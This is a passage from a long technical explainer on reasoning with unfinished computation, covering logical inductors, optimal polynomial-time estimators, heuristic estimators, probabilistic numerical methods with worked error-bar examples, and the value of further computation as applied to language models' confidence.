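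Logical inductors satisfy a stronger condition that rules this out. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the inductor learned that its later probability for φ would be above 95%, its current probability for φ would be at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because of self-referential statements such as "my later probability for this statement will be below 95%". If the later probability is certain to be above 95%, this statement is false, so the inductor should not defer to that probability.

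Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system of reasonable strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

### What logical induction leaves out

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't constrain today's probabilities.

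This is a serious weakness for the question that Hacking and the others left open. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture with "quite a bit of evidence". It was still an open problem then. Levent Alpöge obtained a proof with Anthropic's models only in November 2026, as Aaronson reported. Any logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to prove the hypothesis must eventually price it near $1. But an inductor that priced it at 5 cents in 2016 and another that priced it at 95 cents could both meet the criterion. Provability induction doesn't help, because it applies to long sequences of statements and this was just one.

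There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every theorem and every level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. A program could then decide whether any given statement was provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price was ever below one of these levels after the day given for it. No program can do this for a theory that can describe computations, so no such formula exists.

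The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds its prices by trying one possible set of beliefs after another until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable explanation of the data. That theory is uncomputable, but it helped inspire practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors.

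A third limitation is that a logical inductor has no method for choosing which statements to work on. It assigns a probability to every statement and receives theorems in an order it doesn't control. Savage had asked for a theory that accounted for the time and effort that thinking takes, which logical induction doesn't do. It is also unclear whether logical inductors handle old evidence properly, as Einstein did when he worked out that general relativity explained the already known anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

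### The best forecast an efficient algorithm can make

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a car whose licence plate reads 7614829. A friend offers ten-to-one odds that the number is composite. Ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors, much as in the example near one trillion, gives a chance of about 22% that it is prime, so the bet is a good one. (It loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

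Kosoy is less sure that a probability makes sense for "there are no odd perfect numbers" (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors). Division settles the licence-plate bet in a known amount of time, but a bet on odd perfect numbers might never be settled, because a search could go on without finding one and no one knows in advance whether a proof exists. Kosoy therefore assigns probabilities only to questions drawn from a specified distribution, such as questions about random numbers of a given length.

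Let c(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An efficient algorithm P is an optimal estimator if, for every efficient rival Q,

E[(P(x) − c(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − c(x))²] + ε(k)

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is an error term that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. The squared error is the Brier score, so under this definition no efficient rival can get a noticeably better score on average.

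The calibrated forecasters who tested a number only for divisibility by 2 or only for divisibility by 3 are not optimal, because a rival can easily run both tests. Kosoy proves that any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same probabilities on average, which calibration alone does not guarantee. Optimal estimators are also calibrated, under some technical conditions, and they obey counterparts of the usual rules for adding probabilities and for conditional probability.

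"Efficient" here means polynomial time, which allows a lot of computation. Known algorithms can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would put the probability that the licence plate number is prime at essentially 0 or 1. The 22% is right only for someone limited to mental arithmetic. Cryptography provides a better example. One-way functions, if they exist, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. From any one-way function, one can construct a yes-or-no question about the input that no efficient algorithm can answer from the output noticeably better than by guessing, so the optimal estimate is always 50%.

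Optimal estimators don't always exist. Kosoy can guarantee one for every problem only by giving the algorithm a short string of advice that specifies the best short program to use. This string may be very hard or even impossible to compute.

The more realistic guarantee covers problems for which somebody can efficiently generate questions along with their answers. For example, somebody can multiply two random primes and ask whether the smaller one leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The person who chose the primes knows the answer, but somebody who sees only the product may not be able to work it out. Kosoy's estimator uses a form of machine learning. It generates many questions with their answers, runs every program up to a certain length on those questions, and applies the program with the lowest squared error to the new question.

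For some problems, Kosoy proves that no optimal estimator exists without advice. Suppose all questions of a given size have the same answer. An optimal estimator must do as well as rival estimators with a few extra bits of information, which are enough to encode that answer. So the optimal estimator would have to be perfect, which is impossible if no efficient algorithm can solve the problem. A famous conjecture similarly has one answer and no population of similar questions to average over. Kosoy's theory doesn't solve the reference-class problem, because the user must choose a distribution before using the theory to assign probabilities.

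### Estimates from arguments

Logical inductors and optimal estimators both favour whatever predicts well, even if no one understands why it does. Mathematicians often estimate a single quantity by reasoning about its structure instead. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center tried to make this kind of reasoning precise.

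A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical quantity Y and an argument π, which need not be a proof, and returns an estimate G(Y | π). Further arguments can change the estimate. The algorithm's basic method is to treat two quantities X and Z as independent until an argument shows that they are related, so it estimates the average of XZ as the average of X times the average of Z.

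Twin primes show how this works. Near one trillion, about 3.6% of numbers are prime. If the primality of N and of N + 2 were independent, both would be prime for 0.13% of all N. But N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 0.26%. Also, if N isn't a multiple of 3, then N + 2 is a multiple of 3 half of the time, not a third, which lowers the estimate to 0.20%. Similar corrections for all larger primes lower it to 0.17%. This reasoning leads us to expect infinitely many twin primes, but it doesn't prove that there are.

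Unlike logical induction, a method like this would estimate a single quantity immediately, without a track record or a distribution of similar questions. It would also show which argument caused each change in the estimate.

The main objection is that nobody had such an algorithm. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed consistency conditions that a heuristic estimator should satisfy and reported that no existing candidate satisfied them. They left open the problem of finding one that accepts good arguments but not spurious ones. Selective arguments could also distort an estimate. For example, someone who wanted a high estimate for twin primes could include the correction for even numbers, omit the one for multiples of 3, and stop at 0.26%.

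In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

They also proposed a stronger condition: when an estimator has only some of the arguments, its estimate of what it would output given all of them should equal its current output. A logical inductor's expectations about its future prices have a similar property. Such conditions are hard to check, so they tried requiring zero average error over a distribution of quantities instead, but ran into obstacles on both problems they studied.

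*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for a related problem, estimating the probability that a small language model will produce a particular output so rare that random sampling would almost never find it. One set of methods extrapolates from the model's internal activity. Another, importance sampling, searches for inputs likely to produce the output and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Both did better than random sampling in these tests, and importance sampling did best.

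A more basic worry is that some mathematical facts may hold for no reason that anyone could find. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) makes this question precise with a conjecture about reversible circuits. Suppose a random reversible circuit turns 30 bits into 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 such cases are expected. A circuit with none would be an extremely unlikely coincidence. Neyman conjectures that, for circuits of every size, each circuit with no such cases has a short explanation that an efficient program can check, and that the same program would reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it received. If the conjecture is false, some of these coincidences have no short explanation that such a program could check, and a heuristic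 estimator might have no argument for predicting them.

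## Numerical methods that estimate their own error

Numerical software also deals with unfinished computations, but more information is usually available about the answer than when someone judges a famous conjecture. The unknown is a number or a function, nearby function values tend to be similar, and each step of the calculation yields a definite fact. Probabilistic numerics uses this structure to put a probability distribution on the result. The programmer chooses a prior distribution for the unknown quantity. The program then treats each function value or matrix product it computes as a measurement and updates the distribution by Bayes' theorem.

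Henri Poincaré seems to have had a similar idea in the nineteenth century. F. M. Larkin worked it out for integrals in 1972, Persi Diaconis set out an agenda for it in 1988, and Anthony O'Hagan developed Bayesian integration rules a few years later. In 2015 Hennig and colleagues connected this scattered work with newer results on linear algebra, optimization and differential equations, and issued a "call to arms" for such methods.

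### One integral, several error bars

The area under x² between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/3. A program that can only evaluate the function at chosen points might estimate the area with the trapezoid rule. With ten intervals of width 0.1, the rule gives 0.335, which is too high by 0.0017.

The programmer can get an error bar by using Brownian motion as the prior. A Brownian path starts at zero. Its change over a stretch of length h is random, with mean zero and variance σ²h, where σ sets the scale of the changes. Changes over separate stretches are independent.

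Once the program has computed x² at two neighbouring points, the average of all Brownian paths through those two values is the straight line between them. The average area is therefore exactly what the trapezoid rule gives. Individual paths bulge above or below the line, and the area between path and line has variance σ²h³/12. With n intervals of width h = 1/n, these variances add up to

variance = σ² × n × h³/12 = σ²/(12n²)

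The error bar, meaning one standard deviation, is therefore σ/(√12 × n).

This formula contains none of the function's values. Briol, Oates and colleagues (2017) point out in *Probabilistic Integration* that the variance depends only on the prior and on where the program evaluates the function. With σ fixed at 1, x² and 1,000x² would get the same error bar, although the trapezoid rule's error is a thousand times larger for the second.

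So the program has to estimate σ from the values it has computed. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the σ that makes those values most probable. For Brownian motion, this means squaring the change over each interval, dividing by h, and averaging. With ten intervals, x² changes by 0.01, then 0.03, and so on up to 0.19:

σ² = (0.01² + 0.03² + … + 0.19²) ÷ 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.133
error bar = √0.133 ÷ (√12 × 10) = 0.0105

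That is about six times the true error. With 100 intervals, the error bar is 0.00033 and the true error is 0.000017, so the error bar is 20 times too wide. The ratio is about 2√n for n intervals, so the program's error bars become more underconfident as it uses more intervals.

The cause is that Brownian paths are far more jagged than x². The function climbs smoothly, but maximum likelihood counts the climb as random jitter. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues studied cross-validation as an alternative in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2023). Cross-validation hides each value in turn, predicts it from the others, and sets σ from the size of the prediction errors. A steady slope no longer counts as jitter, because the hidden value can be predicted from the values on either side. The last point has a neighbour on only one side, so they also proposed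 interior cross-validation, which skips the first and last points. They proved that cross-validation keeps error bars in proportion to the real errors for a wider range of smooth functions than maximum likelihood does, and that interior cross-validation does so for a still wider range.

Their theorems are about the function's value at a single point. Applying the same formulas to the area under x² gives a less tidy picture:

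| Intervals | True error | Error bar, maximum likelihood | Error bar, cross-validation | Error bar, interior cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0105 | 0.0056 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.000017 | 0.00033 | 0.000058 | 0.000004 |

The interior version is the best of the three at individual points, but at 100 intervals its error bar for the area is four times too narrow. Because x² curves upward everywhere, the straight lines lie above it in every interval and the errors add up. The Brownian prior treats errors in different intervals as independent, so many of them should cancel. With ordinary cross-validation, the error bar for the area stays about 3.5 times too wide. The ratio is steady only because the error bars at individual points become increasingly too wide, which happens to offset the mistaken assumption that errors cancel.

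All three error bars belong to the same estimate, 0.335 for ten intervals. Hennig and colleagues found that, across numerical methods, one classical method typically corresponds to a family of priors that give the same estimate but different uncertainties. They call the choice among these priors uncertainty calibration. This choice needs its own evidence, because a proof that a method's estimates converge doesn't show that its error bars are the right size.

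Other priors change the estimate as well. For the bumpy function exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), Hennig and colleagues tried a prior that assumes very smooth functions. The estimate converged much faster than the trapezoid rule's, and its error bars shrank at roughly the right rate. They then repeated the experiment on a jagged function drawn from the prior that corresponds to the trapezoid rule. The trapezoid rule's error bars were well calibrated, but the smooth prior's were far too narrow. Strong assumptions can therefore save computation, at the risk of severe overconfidence if they are false.

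The prior therefore plays much the same role as the reference class does in forecasts about prime numbers. An error bar can be right on average over functions drawn from the prior but badly wrong for the functions people actually integrate.

### Too little data or too little computing

Brownian motion is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. Statisticians use a Gaussian process as a prior when learning an unknown function from n noisy measurements. Bayes' theorem turns this prior into another Gaussian process, whose mean is the prediction at each input and whose variance measures the remaining uncertainty.

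With n measurements, the exact calculation requires solving n linear equations in n unknowns, which takes on the order of n³ steps. For 50,000 measurements that is more than 100 trillion steps, so software usually approximates the solution. The approximation adds its own error, which standard methods leave out of the reported variance.

Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, treat the solution of the equations as one more unknown quantity with a prior. In each iteration, their program multiplies the matrix of covariances by a vector, which reveals one new fact about the solution, and updates its distribution. After i iterations the variance of the prediction at x is

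total = [k(x,x) − k(x,X) K⁻¹ k(X,x)] + [k(x,X) (K⁻¹ − Cᵢ) k(X,x)]

X stands for the measured inputs, K is the n-by-n matrix of covariances between the measurements (including noise), and Cᵢ is the program's current approximation to K⁻¹. The first bracket is what Wenger and colleagues call mathematical uncertainty. It would remain even if the program finished the calculation, and only more data could reduce it. The second bracket is computational uncertainty, which shrinks to zero as the iterations continue.

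Both brackets contain K⁻¹, which is exactly what the program can't afford to compute. But it cancels in the sum:

total = k(x,x) − k(x,X) Cᵢ k(X,x)

The program has built Cᵢ from only i vectors, so this expression is cheap.

Suppose, for example, that an unknown value has a prior variance of 1. Two uncorrelated measurements each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the unknown value, so each removes 0.6² = 0.36 of the prior variance. A program that has processed only the first measurement reports a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Of this, 0.28 is mathematical uncertainty, which would remain after processing both measurements, and 0.36 is computational uncertainty, which processing the second would remove. The program can find the total of 0.64 without processing the second measurement.

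A user who sees only the 0.64, however, can't tell whether to run more computation or collect more data. Finding how much of the uncertainty comes from each source generally requires the compute-intensive calculation that the method was designed to avoid.

Wenger and colleagues also prove a worst-case guarantee. If h is the true function and mᵢ is the prediction after i iterations, then at any input outside the training data

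|h(x) − mᵢ(x)| ≤ ‖h‖ × √(total variance at x + noise variance)

The factor ‖h‖, a norm defined by the kernel, measures how large and rough the function is. No smaller bound of this form would hold for every function. The bound covers error from both stopping early and limited data. Previously, such a guarantee was possible only for exact calculations. However, users rarely know ‖h‖, so the bound is more useful for comparing the possible error at different points than for estimating the error's actual size. A worst-case bound may also be much larger than the typical error, so this theorem doesn't establish calibration.

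They tested the method on standard regression datasets with between 5,287 and 57,247 training points. In one comparison, it gave identical predictions to a widely used program based on conjugate gradients, a fast iterative method for linear equations, and almost identical scores for its probabilities. The new method needed about half the computation because it obtained the variance from quantities it had already calculated.

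The other comparison was with a popular approximation that summarizes the data by a small set of representative points. Given the same points, the new method predicted more accurately on all the datasets, even though Wenger and colleagues had tuned the settings for the approximation. The comparison doesn't hold computing time equal, since the new method's time grows with the square of the number of measurements and the approximation's grows in proportion to it. Still, it shows that the extra computation improved the predictions as well as the error bars.

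### Solvers for linear equations

Conjugate gradients are a popular choice for these calculations because they converge quickly, but the resulting error bars are usually too wide. A probabilistic solver for the equations Ax = b in effect measures the unknown x along one direction at a time. The formulas for updating a normal distribution assume that these directions were chosen without any knowledge of x. But conjugate gradients compute each direction from b and the results so far, and b depends on x. The directions therefore carry information about x that the update ignores.

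Each system of equations has only one solution, so a test of calibration needs many systems. In 2022 Jon Cockayne and colleagues published a formal definition of calibration for these solvers. A true solution is drawn from the prior, and the solver is run on the corresponding problem. If the solver is calibrated, the true solution should look like a random draw from the distribution that the solver returns. For normal distributions, this means the error divided by the reported standard deviation follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero wherever the reported variance is zero.

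Researchers can use simulation to check whether a solver is calibrated. They run it many times and record the percentile at which the true answer falls in each distribution it reports. If the solver is calibrated, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If its error bars are too wide, too many percentiles fall near 50, and if they are too narrow, too many fall near 0 and 100.

Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2025), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, ran this test 1,000 times on the method of Wenger and colleagues, stopping the solver after five iterations. With conjugate gradients, the histogram had the hump, and a calibrated solver would produce a histogram at least that uneven less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0084). They then replaced conjugate gradients with the Gauss–Seidel method, which solves the equations in a fixed order, each for one unknown, using the latest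 values of the others, and then repeats. The test then showed no sign of miscalibration (p = 0.67). They also proved that, under mild conditions, a calibrated linear solver makes the whole Gaussian process calibrated if the unknown function comes from the prior.

On real temperature data, where the theorem gives no guarantee, the Gauss–Seidel version again passed a test of this kind and the conjugate-gradient version failed. The Gauss–Seidel version's predictions improved faster at first, but the conjugate-gradient version's predictions were better after more iterations. The Gauss–Seidel version also needs a lot of computation when the user wants predictions at many inputs, and it has to run again for each new set of inputs.

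A single unknown number shows why a fixed procedure is calibrated. Suppose each step of a solver multiplies the distance between its estimate and the true solution x* by a constant g. The prior has mean x₀ and standard deviation s, and the solver starts from x₀. After one step:

reported standard deviation = g × s
actual error = g × (x₀ − x*)

If x* came from the prior, then x₀ − x* has standard deviation s, so the error has standard deviation g × s, as reported. This holds whether each step halves the error, removes only 1% of it, or even doubles it. With conjugate gradients, the multiplier g depends on x*, so the argument fails.

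Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne (2026) proved in *Affine Tracing* that any solver made of affine steps is calibrated if each step leaves the true solution unchanged, even when the steps differ. An affine step multiplies the current estimate by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Earlier proofs required every step to be the same and also assumed a technical condition that is hard to check.

They describe a trade-off in the field between calibration and convergence, since the fast solvers were miscalibrated and the calibrated ones were slow. To ease it, they wrote a program that automatically converts ordinary code for an affine solver into a probabilistic solver. They applied it to multigrid methods, which use a coarse version of a problem to speed up the solution of the fine one. On a global temperature map with 36,450 training points, the multigrid version's error fell much faster than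 that of Gauss–Seidel or conjugate gradients, although it levelled off after a few iterations. The theorem still doesn't cover conjugate gradients and related methods, which are the standard tools for very large systems in which most coefficients are zero.

Other researchers have tried to repair conjugate gradients directly. One approach runs some extra iterations and uses them to estimate the error left at the point where the solver would have stopped. In its ideal form, this gets the overall width of the distribution exactly right, but it is still miscalibrated. For example, if only one direction remains unexplored, the error is always exactly one standard deviation, when it should exceed one standard deviation about a third of the time.

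*Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG* (Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne, 2025) fixes this by adding random noise to the estimate. If the extra iterations reached the exact solution, the method would return that solution plus noise of the reported size. The result would be perfectly calibrated, but the noise would make a known answer less accurate. In practice the extra iterations stop much earlier, and the method then wrongly reports zero error in the directions it hasn't explored.

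The extra iterations could be used to improve the estimate instead, but Vyas and colleagues argue that a calibrated answer can be more useful than a somewhat better one that still has a large error. That is plausible when another program will use the error bar, for instance to decide how much weight to give the result. It is much less persuasive for a user who only wants the solution.

### Choosing the next step from the estimated error

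A differential equation specifies how fast a quantity changes, and a solver computes the path the quantity follows. Euler's method, the simplest solver, follows the current slope in a straight line for a short time h, recalculates the slope and repeats. Each step introduces a small error because the true slope changes during the step, so the next step starts from the wrong place.

Conrad, Girolami and colleagues (2015), in *Probability Measures for Numerical Solutions of Differential Equations*, turn an ordinary solver into a probabilistic one by adding a small random number after every step. They scale its variance to match the error the solver typically makes over a step of that length. Running the randomized solver many times gives a set of paths whose spread shows how errors build up. With noise of the right size, the randomized solver converges at the same rate as the original.

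The spread is useful when the solver is part of a larger calculation. For instance, scientists often estimate an unknown constant by solving an equation with many candidate values and comparing the solutions with data. Conrad and colleagues found that if the steps were too long and the solver gave no error estimate, the range for the constant could be misleadingly narrow. The randomized solver kept the range suitably wide. They also found that in some earlier Bayesian solvers, part of the reported variance was the same for every equation, much like the error bar for x² before anyone had estimated σ.

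Bosch, Hennig and Tronarp (2020), in *Calibrated Adaptive Probabilistic ODE Solvers*, use the uncertainty to choose the length of each step as the solver runs. Their solver maintains a normal distribution over the solution and its first q derivatives. It predicts the state after a step of length h, calculates the slope that the differential equation gives at that state, and compares it with the predicted slope. The size of the mismatch sets the scale of the uncertainty, as the changes in x² did for the integral.

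From this scale the solver calculates the error to expect from the current step, and divides it by the user's tolerance to get a ratio E. If E is at most 1, it accepts the step. Otherwise it discards the step and tries again. In both cases the next step length is

new h = 0.9 × h × (1/E)^(1/(q+1))

Suppose q is 3 and the expected error is 16 times the tolerance. Then (1/16)^(1/4) is 1/2, and the solver repeats the step at 0.45 times its length. If the expected error is a sixteenth of the tolerance, the solver accepts the step and makes the next one 1.8 times as long.

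Bosch and colleagues tried this on the Van der Pol oscillator, an equation whose solution can alternate between slow drift and very fast jumps. The step length ranged from about 0.01 during the slow stretches to less than 0.00000001 during the jumps. The solver finished in about one second, after 23,824 steps, of which it rejected 6,977. They calculated that using the shortest step length throughout would have required 630 million steps and more than seven hours.

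Ordinary solvers also adapt their steps, using less formal error estimates, so most of this saving isn't special to probabilistic methods. The Dormand–Prince method, a standard adaptive solver, is a fairer comparison. On a predator–prey model, the best of the probabilistic solvers needed fewer evaluations of the equation and its derivatives than Dormand–Prince to reach a given accuracy.

The solver chooses each step size using only the error from that step, as if it had started the step at the exact solution. Limiting the error of each step doesn't limit the total error at the end, which was 0.06 in the oscillator run. The solver also reports an error bar for the total, and Bosch and colleagues compared these error bars with the real errors in a separate test on a model of nerve cells. Re-estimating the scale at each step mostly gave better calibration than using one scale for the whole run.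 The solvers that used the equation's derivatives had the smallest errors but tended to be underconfident.

### Objections

Critics often call Bayesian priors arbitrary, and they have some justification here, since nobody produces a function like x² by drawing a random path. But ordinary error bounds require assumptions too. The usual bound for the trapezoid rule, for example, assumes a limit on how sharply the function bends. Stating the assumptions as a prior at least lets the program check them against the values it computes, for example by cross-validation.

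But no finite number of function values can confirm a prior. If the function were x² plus a tall, narrow spike between 0.52 and 0.58, a program with ten intervals would miss the spike and return the same estimate and error bar as for x² alone, however much area the spike contained. Briol and colleagues prove that their error estimates are sound when the prior suits the function, and acknowledge that checking whether it does can be difficult.

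Computing time is a separate problem. Bayesian integration with n function values generally takes on the order of n³ steps, whereas the trapezoid rule only adds up n numbers. Special combinations of priors and evaluation points can reduce this greatly, and with a Brownian motion prior the error bar takes just one more pass through the values. Hennig and colleagues left open how small the overhead could become in general. The overhead matters least when each function value takes a long time to compute, as in the oil reservoir model that Briol and colleagues used as one of their examples.

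The most damaging objection is that classical error estimates are good enough, and the integral of x² supports it. The trapezoid rule gives 0.340 with five intervals and 0.335 with ten. For smooth functions, halving the interval width divides the error by about four, so the error left in the second result should be about a third of the difference between the two. Here that estimate is 0.005/3, or about 0.0017, which is exactly the actual error. None of the three Bayesian error bars came as close.

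Hennig and colleagues reply that such estimates are informal. They help a program decide when to stop, but usually can't serve as the variance of a probability distribution, so the next program in a chain has no principled way to use them. This can lead to overconfident parameter estimates, as Conrad and colleagues found. The argument for probabilistic methods is therefore strongest when one calculation feeds into another and the numerical error is too large to ignore. For a single smooth integral, the classical estimate is simpler and better.

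*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) reviews probabilistic numerics and several classical ways to estimate errors in engineering software. It distinguishes numerical error from errors in the equations and in their parameters. A probabilistic solver's error bar covers only numerical error, so a weather model that leaves out an important physical process can give a bad forecast even if its solver is perfectly calibrated.

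### What carries over to a language model's reasoning

Like the intermediate results of these methods, those of a reasoning chain are evidence about the final answer. The distinction between the two sources of uncertainty also applies to language models. A model may be unsure of an obscure date because it never learned it, and unsure of a long product because it hasn't finished multiplying. More reasoning can settle the product but may not help with the date. A single confidence figure, like the total variance in a Gaussian process, could be accurate in both cases without showing which kind of uncertainty is present.

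The problem with conjugate gradients is also relevant to a model's reasoning. A model chooses each step based on the previous ones, and may try several approaches until one gives a neat result. A confidence estimate that treats the successful approach as if it had been fixed in advance ignores this selection. Ignoring selection made the linear solver's error bars too wide, but in a search for neat results it could easily make confidence too high, because wrong approaches can also give neat results.

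The mathematics mostly doesn't carry over to chains of text, because there is no tractable prior over them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 tokens. A language model assigns a probability to each chain, but this is the probability that it would write the chain, not that the chain's conclusion is true. Updating on an intermediate result would also require summing over an astronomical number of continuations, whereas for Gaussian processes a few matrix formulas do the equivalent sums exactly.

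The calibration theorem for linear solvers depends on each solver step leaving the true solution unchanged. Further reasoning doesn't have this property either, because a language model can reach the correct answer and then replace it with a wrong one. There is also no known rate at which the model's errors shrink, so nobody can calculate how many more tokens it needs in the way that Bosch and colleagues calculate the next step length.

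We can still run a model several times on the same question and compare its answers, much as we would with the randomized solver of Conrad and colleagues. But they matched the size of the noise to the solver's error, and nothing similar ties the randomness in a model's choice of tokens to its mistakes. A model that misreads a question the same way every time will give the same wrong answer each time, so its answers will show no spread. Similarly, the trapezoid rule's errors on x² all had the same sign, so an error bar that assumed they would partly cancel was too narrow.

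The simulation test is easier to transfer, because it needs only problems with known answers and a record of the forecasts. A developer can run a model on thousands of such problems, stop it at various points, and compare its stated chances of success with how often it is right. As with a prior over functions, the result applies only to questions like those in the test. Error bars calibrated for Brownian paths are 20 times too wide for x² at 100 intervals, and a confidence scale fitted to school mathematics may be just as wrong for research problems.

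## What one more computation is worth

A system that knows how likely its current answer is to be right can use that figure to decide whether to keep computing. More computation is worth its cost only if the result might lead the system to act differently, and better, than it would now. The value of computation puts a number on this:

value of computation = expected utility of the best action after seeing the result − expected utility of the best action now − cost of the computation

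The first term is an average over the results that the computation might produce, weighted by how likely the system thinks each one is.

James Matheson and I. J. Good independently published this idea in 1968. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that Matheson drew on a then-recent theory of what new information is worth to a decision-maker, while Good wanted to control the search in a chess program. Good used the name Type II rationality for behaviour that takes into account the time and effort of reasoning, as Savage had asked. Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) applied the idea to medical decisions, in which a patient may get worse while the computer is still working. In work published up to 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory that treats each step of a search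 as a decision like any other.

### A check that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −2, and giving no answer scores 0. The system assigns answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance.

answer A now: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2
answer B now: 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8

Silence is better than either, so stopping now is worth 0. (With these payoffs, an answer beats silence only when its chance of being right is above two thirds.)

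The system can also run a check that names the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. The check will name A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and A's probability will then rise to 0.54/0.58, or 93%. Otherwise it will name B, whose probability will rise to 0.36/0.42, or 86%. Both figures are above two thirds, so the system will give whichever answer the check names, and it will be right 90% of the time:

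value of checking = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70

The system should therefore run the check if it costs less than 0.70.

A system that treats its own probabilities as accurate will never calculate a negative value for one more computation, leaving aside the time and resources it uses, because the system could always ignore the result. The value is zero when no possible result would change what the system does. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program calculates the probability that her lungs are failing. Doctors should put her on a ventilator if that probability is above a threshold, which depends on the harm of ventilating her needlessly and the harm of leaving her untreated.

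The program maintains an upper and a lower bound on the probability, and in a typical run the gap between them halved every 36 seconds. Suppose that after 72 seconds the bounds are 65% and 90%, and the threshold for using the ventilator is 60%. The exact probability is still unknown, but it must be above the threshold, so more computing would only delay treatment.

Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, applied the same reasoning to unfinished proofs. Their program tested whether a conclusion followed from some premises by searching for a counterexample, a case in which the premises were true and the conclusion false. If it searched every case without finding one, the conclusion followed. In 750 randomly generated problems, the conclusion followed 30% of the time. When it didn't follow, the program found a counterexample within the first 40% of the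 search in 80% of cases. If the program has got that far without finding one, the probability that the conclusion follows is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 68%

We can value this search using the payoffs from the first example. Before the search, the best answer is that the conclusion doesn't follow, which is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.10. The search will find a counterexample with probability 0.56 and earn 1. Otherwise the program will answer that the conclusion follows, with 68% confidence, which is worth only 0.05. The average is 0.58, so the search is worth 0.48, not counting the time it takes. When Horvitz and Klein reordered the search, the program found 92% of the counterexamples by the same point, which raises the value of the search to 0.73.

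This calculation requires knowing what share of the search is complete. The program can track this in simple propositional logic, but in richer logics the space of cases can keep growing as the program works.

### How miscalibration distorts the choice

A system judges the value of more computation using its own probabilities, so errors in them can lead it to compute too little or too much. The table shows how much the check appears to be worth to systems with different levels of confidence in A.

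| Confidence in A | Best action now | Value of stopping | Value of checking | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Silence | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 70% | Answer A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 80% | Answer A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 90% | Answer A | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 98% | Answer A | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

Suppose a system is 98% confident in A on questions where A is right only 60% of the time. Even if the check returned B, the system would still give A a probability of 84% and answer A. Since no result would change its answer, it assigns the check a value of zero. It answers immediately, expecting to earn 0.94, but its true expected payoff is −0.2. A calibrated system would run the check and expect to earn 0.70 minus the cost of the check.

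Milder overconfidence may do no harm. A system that says 80% when the true probability is 60% would still run any check that costs less than 0.30, and would give whichever answer the check returned. The check becomes worthless to the system only when the system's confidence passes 18/19, or about 95%.

Underconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose a system gives A a 60% chance of being right on questions where A is right 98% of the time, and the check costs 0.10. At 60% confidence, the expected net gain from the check is 0.60, so the system runs it and gives the answer it returns. This lowers the system's accuracy from 98% to 90%, and it earns an average of 0.60 after the cost of the check, instead of the 0.94 it would have earned by answering A at once. Less than a third of the loss is the cost of the check. The rest comes from switching to B whenever the check returns B, although A is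 still right 84% of the time in those cases. *MetaCtrl* (2026) similarly describes overthinking in reasoning models as a failure to weigh the benefit of more computation against its cost.

Overconfidence is harder to detect from experience than underconfidence. The overconfident system never runs the check, so it has no record of how often the check disagrees with its answer. If it did run the check on 100 questions, it would expect agreement on about 88 and find it on about 58. The underconfident system runs the check every time, expects agreement on 58 questions in 100 and finds it on 88, so it has the data to correct itself. The formula takes the probabilities as given, so it leaves out the value of running checks to find out whether those probabilities are wrong. Developers can make up for this by running the check on a random sample of questions, including those the system would not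 check.

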